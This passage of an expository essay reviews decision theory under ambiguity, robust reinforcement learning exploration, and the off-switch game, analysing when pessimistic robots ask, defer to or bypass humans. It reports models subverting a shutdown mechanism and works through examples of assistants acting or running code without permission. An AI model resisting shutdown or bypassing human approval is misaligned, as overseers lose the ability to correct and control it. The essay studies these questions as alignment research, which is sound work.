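The sophisticated agent foresees that she will search for too long and may give up early to prevent it. She gives up at random, because a chance of stopping hedges against both a futile search and a wrong verdict. She does this only during the few months around the point where her worst case switches. Auster and colleagues find that more ambiguity increases her tendencies to search for too long and to give up early, so it can make her stop later or earlier.

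Someone who allows any probability from 0 to 1 never becomes more doubtful as she searches, because prior-by-prior updating leaves her range unchanged. She is as likely to give up each year as the year before. An expected-utility maximiser who starts with a probability of 0.1 or less wouldn't search at all. Auster and colleagues show more generally that added ambiguity lengthens the average search when a breakthrough is unlikely enough, which is when searching is least worthwhile.

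The theorist searches for too long, and the agent with the two urns refuses to hear which one the coin picked, because the worst case changes for each of them as evidence comes in. Being able to commit to a plan in advance would solve both problems, but it would not help the agent with 100 rounds, whose worst case stays the same throughout.

### A little more sampling, then none

In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, Epstein and Ji (2017) rule out such changes of plan by giving their maxmin agent a rectangular set of priors. She can bet on a known urn, with equal numbers of red and blue balls, or on an unknown urn, where one colour has a majority. She knows the size of the majority but not its colour, and her probability that it is red ranges from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. Before betting, she can watch a noisy signal about the unknown urn for as long as she likes, at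 a constant cost per unit of time.

If ε is above a cutoff, she bets on the known urn without sampling. Below the cutoff, she samples for longer as ε increases. In Epstein and Ji's numerical example, the cutoff is 0.0488. She doesn't sample when ε is 0.05, but when it is 0.04 she samples for about 0.61 units of time on average, calculated for a signal that favours neither colour.

Sampling time barely increases before the cutoff. By the same formula, it is 0.607 units for an expected-utility maximiser with no ambiguity and 0.609 when ε is 0.04. But a range of probabilities from 0.475 to 0.525 is enough to stop all learning. Although these numbers are specific to one signal and one sampling cost, in this case very little extra ambiguity takes a maxmin agent from sampling slightly more than a Bayesian to not sampling at all.

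Both effects have the same cause. When the signal begins to favour one colour, red or blue, the agent predicts what she will see next as though the other were as probable as her set allows. She therefore expects evidence to build up slowly. Ambiguity also makes the unknown urn less attractive, so if she learns at all, she needs a lot of evidence before she will bet on it. Beyond some point, she doesn't think gathering that much is worthwhile.

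Epstein and Ji also consider a statistician who must accept one of two hypotheses and has no safe option like the known urn. If every expected-utility maximiser with a prior in her set would stop and accept a given hypothesis, so does she. But when the payoffs are symmetric, she may stop even when all of them would continue. The theorist could err in the opposite direction and keep searching after an expected-utility maximiser with one of her priors would have stopped. The difference comes from the rectangular set, which lets the statistician combine the most pessimistic views of each coming piece of evidence, even if none of her original priors supports all of those views. Evidence then looks less useful to her than it does under any one of those priors.

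*Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly* (Georgalos and Hey, 2019) reports a test of the urn model on 114 people in York. The known bag held 50 red and 50 blue tokens, and the unknown bag held 100 tokens, with 65 or 80 of one colour. A winning bet paid 10 pounds, and watching the signal cost 2 or 4 pence a second. Subjects chose to watch in 64 per cent of rounds, although expected-utility maximisers would have watched in nearly all of them. Fourteen people rarely watched and usually bet on the known bag when they didn't watch, as the model predicts for someone above the cutoff.

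Other results fit the model less well. In about a quarter of the rounds in which subjects didn't watch, they bet on the unknown bag, which doesn't suggest ambiguity aversion. In 14 per cent of the rounds in which they did watch, they then bet on the known bag, which the model rules out. With the smaller majority, they also watched for less time when watching was cheaper. Some people do pass up useful evidence and stay with known odds, but these results don't show that they weighed its value as Epstein and Ji describe.

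Ambiguity can also lead an agent to consider more options. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) studies someone who must decide how much to learn about the options on a menu when attention takes effort. More ambiguity about the prior never shrinks the set of options she seriously considers, and may enlarge it. In one numerical example, she considers more options as ambiguity grows, until she considers the whole menu.

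Whether a worst-case agent learns less than a Bayesian therefore depends a good deal on what she gets if she doesn't learn. If she has a safe option, as with the 100 rounds or the standard treatment, she can secure its payoff without learning, and an experiment can only put that payoff at risk. If every choice is ambiguous, acting without more evidence may have the lowest worst-case payoff. This is only a tendency, since the statistician has no safe option and may still stop early.

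### Learners that don't choose their data

A model trained once on a fixed dataset doesn't choose what information to gather, so the question of whether it explores too little doesn't apply.

The training procedure's choice of parameters normally depends on the data, so Savage's complaint doesn't usually apply to it. Engineers usually build the ambiguity set around the data, so different data lead to a different set. The maxmin planner with the medical trial, by contrast, had a fixed set of possible cure rates, and no result could rule any of them out. Savage's complaint would apply to training too if engineers made the ambiguity set large enough to include every distribution, because the procedure would then choose the same parameters whatever the data.

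Too little experimentation is therefore a risk mainly for agents that gather their own data, because their actions determine what they can learn. If such an agent always picks the action with the best worst case, and that worst case includes the losses from experimenting, it may keep choosing the safe option indefinitely.

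## How do robust reinforcement learners gather the data they need?

A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data by trying actions and learns from the rewards they bring. The robust algorithms that provably learn avoid getting stuck with a safe option by assuming the worst case only for uncertainty that more data cannot resolve and being optimistic about everything else.

### Two uncertainties in one model

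The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, collects a reward, and moves to the next state. The transition law gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the action. An episode lasts H steps. A policy specifies what to do in each state at each step.

A robust Markov decision process adds a set of transition laws around the one that governs training. For example, engineers might train a delivery robot in a simulator, knowing that real floors will be more slippery in ways they can't predict. A common choice is to allow every law within a total-variation distance ρ of the training law, so up to a fraction ρ of the probability may shift from some next states to others in deployment. A policy's worst-case value is its lowest expected total reward over the set, and the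 aim is to find the policy that maximizes this value. This is the maxmin rule with transition laws in place of priors.

Most work assumes that the shift can differ independently for each state and action. The set is then rectangular, like the sets of priors that kept Epstein and Schneider's agent from changing her plans, and one can work out the best worst-case value backwards from the last step:

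V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + min over P within ρ of P\*(s, a) of E_P[V(next state)] ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P\*(s, a) is the training law for that state and action.

The agent doesn't know P\*, but it can estimate P\* by acting in the training environment. It also doesn't know how deployment will differ from training, and it can't learn this from any amount of training data. The designer chooses ρ in advance, and it doesn't change as the agent learns.

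### States that training never reaches

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove that a robust reinforcement learner can fail to learn however it explores. Their example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives none. An episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state, which the agent never leaves during training. In the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q, but the agent doesn't know which action has the higher probability.

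Suppose p is 0.9, q is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1. In the worst case, the agent moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1 at each step of deployment. Its worst-case expected total is then 2.79 if it takes the better action and 2.75 if it takes the other. An agent that can only guess therefore loses 0.02 per episode on average, and its losses keep growing at that rate, reaching 20 after 1,000 episodes.

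Regret in this setting is the best worst-case value minus the worst-case value of the policy the agent used, summed over K episodes. If an agent learns, its regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Lu and colleagues build longer problems from this example to show that every algorithm has regret of at least order ρHK on some problem, so its regret per episode there does not shrink towards zero.

Here no action in training produces the evidence, so a different attitude to information would not help. The earlier agents could have gathered evidence, but the one with the two urns refused it and the one with 100 rounds judged it not worth gathering. In this case, an expected-utility maximiser or an agent that explored purely out of curiosity would see exactly the same data. The agent would need a simulator that it could start in any state, or a dataset that already covered the bad state. A tiny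 chance of reaching the bad state in training would hardly help. Lu and colleagues mention a chance of 2 to the power −H, where H is the number of steps, which for 30 steps is about one in a billion.

### Making the unreachable states irrelevant

Learning becomes possible if there is some state from which even the best policy has a worst-case value of 0. A robot that has broken down for good is in such a state. The worst shift then moves probability to that state, where the agent has nothing to learn because no policy can guarantee any reward.

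In the example, we can add a third state, "broken", which gives no reward and which the agent can't leave in training. In the worst case, the agent now goes to the broken state instead of the bad one. Its worst-case total is 2.71 whatever it would have done in the bad state, so its ignorance no longer lowers that total.

More generally, Lu and colleagues show that under this assumption the worst-case expectation equals 1 − ρ times the lowest expectation over a different set of laws, under which no next state is more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as it is in training. With ρ at 0.1, a next state can be at most about 11 per cent more likely. Therefore, only states that the agent can reach in training still matter.

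The assumption suits some problems well. Lu and colleagues apply it to a warehouse that orders stock under shifting demand, with an emergency state that ends normal operation. But engineers can't make the assumption true by adding a "broken" state to their model. In a robust problem, the added state lowers the worst-case value, as it did from 2.79 to 2.71, and it may change which policy is best. It would be harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent would never reach it.

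### Optimism about the unknown, pessimism about the shift

Lu and colleagues' algorithm repeats three steps in every episode:

1. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the frequencies as an estimate P̂ of the training law.
2. It works backwards from the last step to compute an optimistic estimate of the worst-case value of each action, and picks the action with the highest estimate in each state.
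3. It runs this policy in the training environment and adds the results to its data.

The optimistic estimate is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + min over P within ρ of P̂(s, a) of E_P[V(next state)] + bonus(s, a)

where V is the highest Q in the next state. The minimum guards against the shift. The bonus is larger for actions that the agent has seldom tried, and it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tries. The algorithm also keeps a lower estimate, which subtracts the bonus, but uses it only to work out how large the bonus should be.

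Suppose an action either succeeds, leading to a state worth 10, or breaks the robot, an outcome worth 0. The agent has succeeded in 320 of 400 tries with action A and in two of four tries with action B. If ρ is 0.1, the worst shift lowers each action's chance of success by 0.1. We simplify the bonus to 10 divided by the square root of the number of tries.

| Attitude to what it has not learned | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice |
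|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: add the bonus | 7.5 | 9 | B |
| Neutral: leave it out | 7 | 4 | A |
| Pessimistic: subtract it | 6.5 | 0 (cut off from −1) | A |

All three agents are equally pessimistic about the shift, but only the optimistic one tries B. If B keeps succeeding half the time, the agent's estimate of B falls to about 7.2 after ten tries, and it goes back to A. If B turns out to succeed 95 per cent of the time, the agent will stay with it, while the other two will never learn that B is this good.

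The pessimistic agent is much like the maxmin agent with 100 rounds, who gave experiments no value because her worst case included the possibility that they would be a waste. Lu and colleagues' algorithm leaves that possibility out of its worst case. A maxmin agent with a prior for every possible training law would include it, so the algorithm follows the maxmin rule for only one of its two uncertainties.

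With S states and A actions, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

√( min{H, 1/ρ} · H² · S · A · K )

up to logarithmic factors. The regret per episode therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, and halving it takes four times as many. To find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best, the algorithm needs about min{H, 1/ρ} · H² · S · A / ε² episodes.

Surprisingly, this number falls as ρ grows. With episodes of 100 steps and ρ at 0.1, it is a tenth of the number for ordinary reinforcement learning. More ambiguity makes learning easier here, whereas a little more ambiguity stopped all sampling in Epstein and Ji's problem. In the worst case the agent may break down at any step, so distant rewards count for less and it needs to know less about them. It may well explore distant states less for the same reason, but it also has less to gain there under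 its objective.

### Other ways to describe the shift

In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) do not need the zero-value state because they measure the shift with the chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergences. These become infinite if a shifted distribution gives any probability to a next state that has none in training, so their uncertainty sets exclude such shifts. In Lu and colleagues' first example, the good state could then lead only to itself, and the bad state would no longer matter.

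For chi-square sets, their algorithm needs close to the minimum number of samples possible for any algorithm. For Kullback–Leibler sets, the number grows as the rarest transition under the best robust policy becomes rarer, so states that are almost unreachable are a problem again. The upper bound also contains a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ for episodes of ten steps. Their lower bound doesn't contain this factor, so a better algorithm or proof might remove it.

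This approach is sensible if engineers are confident that deployment will contain nothing that training can't produce, but its guarantee doesn't apply if they are wrong. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) includes this difficulty in its regret bound, which grows with a coefficient that reflects how much more often the worst case visits a state than training does. In the two-state example, training never visits the bad state, so the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

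These results all compare the learner with the policy that has the best worst-case performance across environments close to the true training environment. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) makes the same comparison but doesn't rely on a separate estimate for every state. None of them counts the reward the agent collects during training.

### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

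Another line of work has the agent learn directly from the environment it has to act in. In Kosoy (2024), *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a hypothesis assigns each action a set of distributions over outcomes instead of a single distribution. One hypothesis is true, but the agent doesn't know which. In each round, nature may pick any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen action, and its pick may depend on everything that has happened so far.

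One of Kosoy's examples is a controller that sets a city's traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach and another to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of leisure trips is constant, so the controller can learn it. But the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and it can change from day to day in ways the controller can't learn.

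Write h(x) for the true set of distributions when the agent takes action x, and r for the reward. Over N rounds, regret is

N · max over x of min over P in h(x) of E_P[r]  −  expected total reward

This measure of regret compares the agent with the guarantee it could have had by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. When an environment can change unpredictably, theorists more often compare the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight, which is more demanding. Appel and Kosoy point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that for some robust Markov decision processes, regret measured against the best fixed action must grow exponentially with episode length.

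Even under the weaker comparison, the agent can do better than its worst case when the environment is more favorable. Several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, if an action's average reward is always 0.8, "at least 0.7" and "at least 0.8" both hold. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis will earn at least about as much reward as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers.

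Kosoy proves that regret need only grow with the square root of the number of rounds when the hypotheses have a suitable linear structure. But the agent usually has to see more than its reward. It often learns slowly if it sees only the reward and each hypothesis only sets a limit on the expected reward. Appel and Kosoy also prove a square-root bound for robust Markov decision processes, but their algorithm takes too much computation to be practical for large problems.

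Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, identify a special case that a fast algorithm can solve with square-root regret. They also show that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so fast algorithms for those probably don't exist. They are interested in this problem partly because of AI alignment. An AI system's environment contains people and other AI systems, and the system is unlikely to have a complete model of agents as complex as itself.

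A simpler version of the algorithm, with somewhat higher regret, also combines optimism with worst-case choice. For each action, the agent keeps a set of average outcomes that it considers possible, which starts out empty. The agent first tries actions whose sets are empty, and otherwise takes the action whose set has the best worst case. It repeats that action many times, averages the outcomes, and enlarges the action's set if the average falls outside it.

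The guessed sets tend to leave out bad outcomes that the agent has no evidence for, so its worst cases are usually too optimistic. If an action does worse than expected, the agent learns something. The maxmin agent with 100 rounds, by contrast, allowed for every possible payoff from the start, so no result could have been worse than she feared.

### Do cautious agents explore less in practice?

Very few experiments show how robust learners gather data. Most test how well the finished policy copes with a shift. For example, *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports that training with a radius of 0.2 instead of 0 raised the average return under a large shift from 0.037 to 0.254. A result like this shows that robust training helped, but not whether the agents visited fewer states while they learned.

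Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, recorded where their agents went. Each agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible transition laws and updates it as data come in. This gives a distribution of values for what follows an action, and the agent uses a chosen quantile of it. At the 0.1 quantile, the agent uses a figure that, according to its distribution, has a 90 per cent chance of being too low. At the 0.5 quantile, it is roughly neutral.

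With enough data, this changes the value of the next step by about

z · √( variance of the next state's value / number of visits )

where z is −1.28 for the 0.1 quantile and 0 for the 0.5 quantile. This is much like Lu and colleagues' bonus, but for a cautious agent it is negative. The penalty shrinks as visits accumulate, but it also discourages the agent from making them.

The first test was RiverSwim, a chain of states in which the agent starts at the left end. It can collect a reward of 0.005 there, or swim against the current to a much larger reward at the right end. Song and colleagues ran each agent 100 times. On a chain of six states, the 0.1-quantile agent stayed near the start and kept earning about 0.005 per step. The 0.5-quantile agent reached the right end more often and earned more. The two agents differ only in their quantile, so the 0.1-quantile agent explored less because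 it was more pessimistic.

On a chain of ten states, the agents at the 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 quantiles all stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time. Pessimism can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral agent got stuck too. An agent without a bonus for exploring may fail to find a distant reward.

Caution was useful in the second test, a slippery four-by-four grid with a risky shortcut. The shortcut dropped the agent into a hole 70 or 90 per cent of the time, and each attempt to climb out had a 20 per cent chance of success. All the quantile agents had lower regret than an agent that explores by acting on a transition law drawn at random from its beliefs. The 0.3-quantile agent generally did better than the neutral one and sometimes better than the 0.1-quantile one.

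Song and colleagues' own algorithm starts with low quantiles and raises them over time, mainly for actions it has seldom tried. It had lower regret than the randomly exploring agent in both tests. This seems a reasonable compromise when early mistakes do serious harm, though it works only because the algorithm eventually becomes optimistic.

The experiments used small artificial environments, and the agents were pessimistic about things they could have learned. The results therefore support the warning about maxmin agents, but they don't show whether pessimism about the shift alone reduces exploration. An agent that stays pessimistic about what it hasn't learned needs another source of data, such as a mentor who sometimes acts in its place.

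## Would a pessimistic AI agent avoid asking or deferring to people?

A mentor can supply data only if the learner lets her act. Some AI safety researchers hope that a system that is unsure what people want will ask them and let them switch it off, because it can learn from their response. This reasoning is close to Good's, so one would expect it to fail for agents that sometimes prefer not to know, but whether it does depends on what the agent is unsure about.

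### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first and has three options. It can take an action immediately, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know U, the utility the action would bring her.

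If a(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[a(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. The first term is then the average of max{U, 0}, so Δ cannot be negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this result exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

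For example, suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 4 with probability 0.9 and −6 otherwise. Acting alone is worth 3. If the robot defers, the human will stop a bad action, so deferring is worth 3.6. The robot therefore defers even though it is 90 per cent sure that the human will agree. If the robot were certain that the action was good, Δ would be 0 and the robot would have no reason to keep its off switch.

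Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs more often when less is at stake:

a(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 2, she stops the good action 12 per cent of the time and allows the bad one 5 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth 3.14, still more than acting alone. If β is 4, those error rates rise to 27 and 18 per cent, deferring is worth only 2.52, and the robot acts alone. Acting alone can be right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

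A designer could strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot less sure about U. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants is less useful to the human, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

### Neth's objections

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the theorem relies on implausibly strong assumptions. One is that the robot values learning. Agents with imprecise probabilities may not value it, and Bayesians who doubt that they will conditionalise may not either. A real system has grounds for that doubt, because exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable. Designers might still want a robot with imprecise probabilities, either because they lack the data for precise ones or because many people dislike ambiguity and want their assistants to share that attitude.

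Neth's other objection is that people can give misleading answers because they mishear the question, lie, or deceive themselves about what they want. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if she never errs. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. This threshold falls as Rob becomes surer that she will like the hotel.

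In this second case, Rob still values learning. Deferring means doing whatever Alice says, so Rob can't book if she says no. If she is wrong 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book even if she said no. Neth is not much reassured that such an agent would listen, since it might then ignore the answer.

The theorem was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. Neth points out that once people can err, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and a suitable prior may be just as hard to specify. With a strange prior, a robot might make an irreversible change to the climate without asking anyone.

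These arguments apply to agents that follow a decision rule, and Neth grants that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites an experiment in which models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. An agent with no aversion to ambiguity could do the same because shutdown would stop it from finishing.

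Neth supports the point about imprecise probabilities with general results, such as Bradley and Steele's, but does not apply them to the off-switch game. A maxmin robot's behaviour in the game depends on where the ambiguity lies.

### If the human never errs

If the human always answers correctly, deferring gives the robot U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. In every state, this is at least as good as acting alone or switching off, so a maxmin robot loses nothing by deferring. The human's answer reveals only whether U is positive, but that is all the robot needs to pick the better option, so the answer is as safe as information that fully reveals the state.

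But the maxmin robot may not strictly prefer to defer. If its set includes a prior on which the action is certainly bad, deferring and switching off both have a worst case of 0. If asking lowered its payoff even slightly, it would then switch itself off without asking, much as the agent with 100 rounds wouldn't give up 0.3 to try the new option. This robot would be useless, but it wouldn't override anyone. By contrast, Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot with no uncertainty about the human's utility never defers if asking lowers its payoff, even when the human is perfectly rational. If such a robot is sure that the action is good, it will act without asking.

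### If the robot doesn't know how often the human errs

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The robot still thinks the action is worth 4 with probability 0.9 and −6 otherwise. Deferring is worth

0.9 · (1 − e) · 4 + 0.1 · e · (−6) = 3.6 − 4.2e

If e is below 1/7, or about 14 per cent, this is more than the 3 the robot gets for acting alone. A Bayesian robot that expects an error rate of 0.1 values deferring at 3.18, so it defers. It doesn't have to be sure of the rate, because its choice depends only on the average.

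A maxmin robot that thinks e could be anything from 0 to 0.4 values deferring at its worst case, 1.92, and so acts alone. Letting the robot ask first and then decide for itself would make a Bayesian robot willing to listen, but may not be enough for a maxmin robot.

| Error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting after a "no" | What the robot does after a "no" | Value of asking, then deciding |
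|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | −6 | Stops | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.18 | −1 | Stops | 3.18 |
| 0.2 | 2.76 | 0.92 | Acts | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.92 | 2.57 | Acts | 3 |
| Anything from 0 to 0.4 (maxmin) | 1.92 | −6 | Stops | 1.92 |

A robot that knows the error rate never loses by asking. If the rate is high, it ignores the answer and gets the 3 it would have got without asking. The maxmin robot can't rely on itself to ignore the answer. After a "no", the worst possibility is that the human never errs and the action is certainly bad, so the robot stops. Before it asks, the worst possibility is that she errs 40 per cent of the time, in which case stopping whenever she says no would prevent many good actions. It therefore values asking at 1.92, which is less than 3, and acts alone. As with the two urns, the two worst cases are incompatible, because the human cannot be both infallible and wrong 40 per cent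 of the time.

The robot starts with a probability of 0.9 that the action is good. A "yes" raises this to between 0.93 and 1, and a "no" lowers it to between 0 and 0.86, so there is no dilation. In the earlier coin bet, a tip was useful as long as the agent knew it pointed the right way. Here the robot also needs to know whether a "no" is reliable enough to overturn its strong prior, which it is only if e is below 1/7. If the whole range of e lies below 1/7, asking is worthwhile. If the whole range lies above 1/7, the robot will ignore the answer, so asking does no harm. Only a range that extends both below and above 1/7 makes the robot avoid asking.

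The same thing happens with the human who errs more when less is at stake. At the end of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for robot policies that are robust to a class of human behaviour. A maxmin robot that allows for any β from 0 to 4 is robust in this sense, but it values deferring at 2.52 and acts alone.

Some of the remedies for information aversion would do little for the human here. A robot that could commit to a plan would be willing to ask, but the plan with the best worst case is to act regardless of her answer. With plan-keeping updating or resolute choice, the robot is likewise willing to hear a "no" because it is willing to ignore it. Minimax regret doesn't help either. The expected regret is 0.6 for acting alone and up to 1.68 for deferring. A regret-minimising robot would stop after a "no", so asking would amount to deferring, and it too prefers not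 to ask.

If the designers instead force the robot to ask but let it decide afterwards, the maxmin robot stops after a "no", whereas a Bayesian robot that puts the error rate at 0.2 goes ahead. The maxmin robot's inconsistency over time makes it avoid the question, but also makes it respect the answer. Designers who want to keep people in control could therefore require confirmation before the robot acts, provided that the robot can't get around the requirement.

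### If the robot doubts its own judgement

The result reverses when the robot knows how reliable the human is but not how likely the action is to be good. Suppose she errs exactly 10 per cent of the time, and the chance p that the action is good could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. Acting alone is worth 10p − 6, and deferring is worth 4.2p − 0.6.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting alone | Switching off | Deferring | Gain from deferring |
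|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 2.34 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 3.18 | 0.18 |
| Anything from 0.5 to 0.9 (maxmin) | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The maxmin robot defers, and it gains much more by deferring than a Bayesian robot that is 90 per cent sure of the action. The worst case for every option is now a chance of 0.5, before and after the human answers, so nothing makes the robot change its mind about the question. It would also keep deferring until the human erred 40 per cent of the time, whereas the confident Bayesian stops once she errs more than 14 per cent of the time.

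It would also defer without knowing her error rate, as long as it was sure the rate was below 0.4. If the rate is at most 0.3, for example, deferring guarantees at least 0.5, while switching off is worth 0 and acting alone could be worth −1. The maxmin robot that acted alone was confident in its own view of the action and pessimistic only about the human.

Neth is therefore right that imprecise probabilities remove the guarantee of deference, but they can also make a robot defer when a Bayesian one wouldn't. Designers who want a pessimistic robot to defer should worry less about its pessimism in general than about it having precise beliefs about what people want but vague beliefs about how well they judge. This might happen if the robot had plenty of data on people's preferences in familiar cases but little on how they respond to its proposals.

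### If the human can't tell

Benavoli and colleagues describe the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which the human first sends the robot examples of her preferences and the robot learns her utility from them. They find that if she can err, the robot will defer to her only if it tracks its uncertainty about her utility. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy preferences, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred.

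They also consider a human who can't distinguish two options when their utilities are close. Deferring then has two possible payoffs, one for each option, both reduced by a small penalty for the imprecision. Whether the robot defers can depend on whether it judges this pair by the lower or the higher payoff.

For example, suppose the action is worth 4 with probability 0.78, −6 with probability 0.02 and 1 with probability 0.2, and the human can't tell an action worth 1 from switching off. Acting alone is worth 3.2. If the penalty is 0.1, deferring is worth 3.3 if she allows the action when she is uncertain and 3.1 if she switches the robot off. A robot that uses the lower value acts alone, and one that uses the higher value defers. Here again, pessimism about what an undecided person will do makes the robot less willing to consult her.

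An earlier paper on the same model, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), leaves open whether designers could use what they know about human utility to choose priors that favour deferring, and what happens when the game repeats. If the game repeated and the maxmin robot later found out which actions were good, it might learn the human's error rate from her answers. But it would have to ask to get those answers, and each question leaves it worse off in its worst case.

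### If the robot knows something the human doesn't

A perfectly rational human may still give bad answers if she lacks the robot's information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) study a game in which the human and the robot share the same payoffs and know how the game works, but each sees only part of the situation.

In the paper's main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0.

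| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by saying no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75, the highest possible.

In the earlier example, the person's error rate depends on what the assistant has seen. She is always right when the code is modern and always wrong when it is legacy code, because she then says no on version 1.0, where it would work, and yes on version 2.0, where it wouldn't. This gives the assistant a good reason to bypass her that has nothing to do with ambiguity.

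Pessimism about the operating system can change this. Suppose the assistant doesn't know how common each version is and picks the action with the best worst case, while the person answers as before. Running legacy code is worth 4q − 1, where q is the chance of version 1.0, so the worst case is negative if q could be below a quarter. Asking is no better, because the person would approve the code only on version 2.0, where it fails. The maxmin assistant therefore switches itself off when it has written legacy code, but still asks about modern code. It is less useful than the assistant in Garber and colleagues' solution, but it never runs code without permission.

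Garber and colleagues show that an assistant may ask a person fewer questions when she is better informed. In a variant with three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant's code comes in two types. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is to ask about both types. If she sees the whole number, its best policy is to run one type without asking and ask only about the other. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets them avoid the worst outcome, but only if she can tell from the assistant's asking which type of code it has written.

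Communication solves this problem if the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen, because she then knows at least as much as it does and it can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that a limited channel can make the assistant defer less than it would with no channel. If the person can instead tell the assistant everything she knows, it never needs to defer. In these examples, acting alone serves the shared payoff. Acting alone becomes worrying when that payoff leaves out something the person cares about, as Garber and colleagues think payoff functions often do.

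### A separate rule for asking

The only reason the pessimistic robots so far had to ask was the answer's value in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that plans pessimistically but uses a different rule to decide when to ask.

The agent starts with a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It gives each a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95 per cent. It then finds the policy with the best worst case over this set:

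max over π of  min over ν in M(β) of  V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the discounted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that policy π would earn if model ν were correct. The agent follows the maxmin rule, except that each model is a single hypothesis and the set changes as the agent learns. A larger β makes the agent more pessimistic.

The agent also has a mentor, who may be a human and who chooses an action whenever the agent hands over to her. To decide whether to do so, the agent follows three steps:

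1. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both models were correct.
3. It hands over if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0.

Suppose the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and it gives a 10 per cent chance to models in which the mentor would earn 0.9. In the others, she would earn no more than 0.5. If the agent draws one of the favourable models, it asks when the margin is below 0.4. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, that happens 20 per cent of the time, so the agent's overall probability of asking at this step is 2 per cent.

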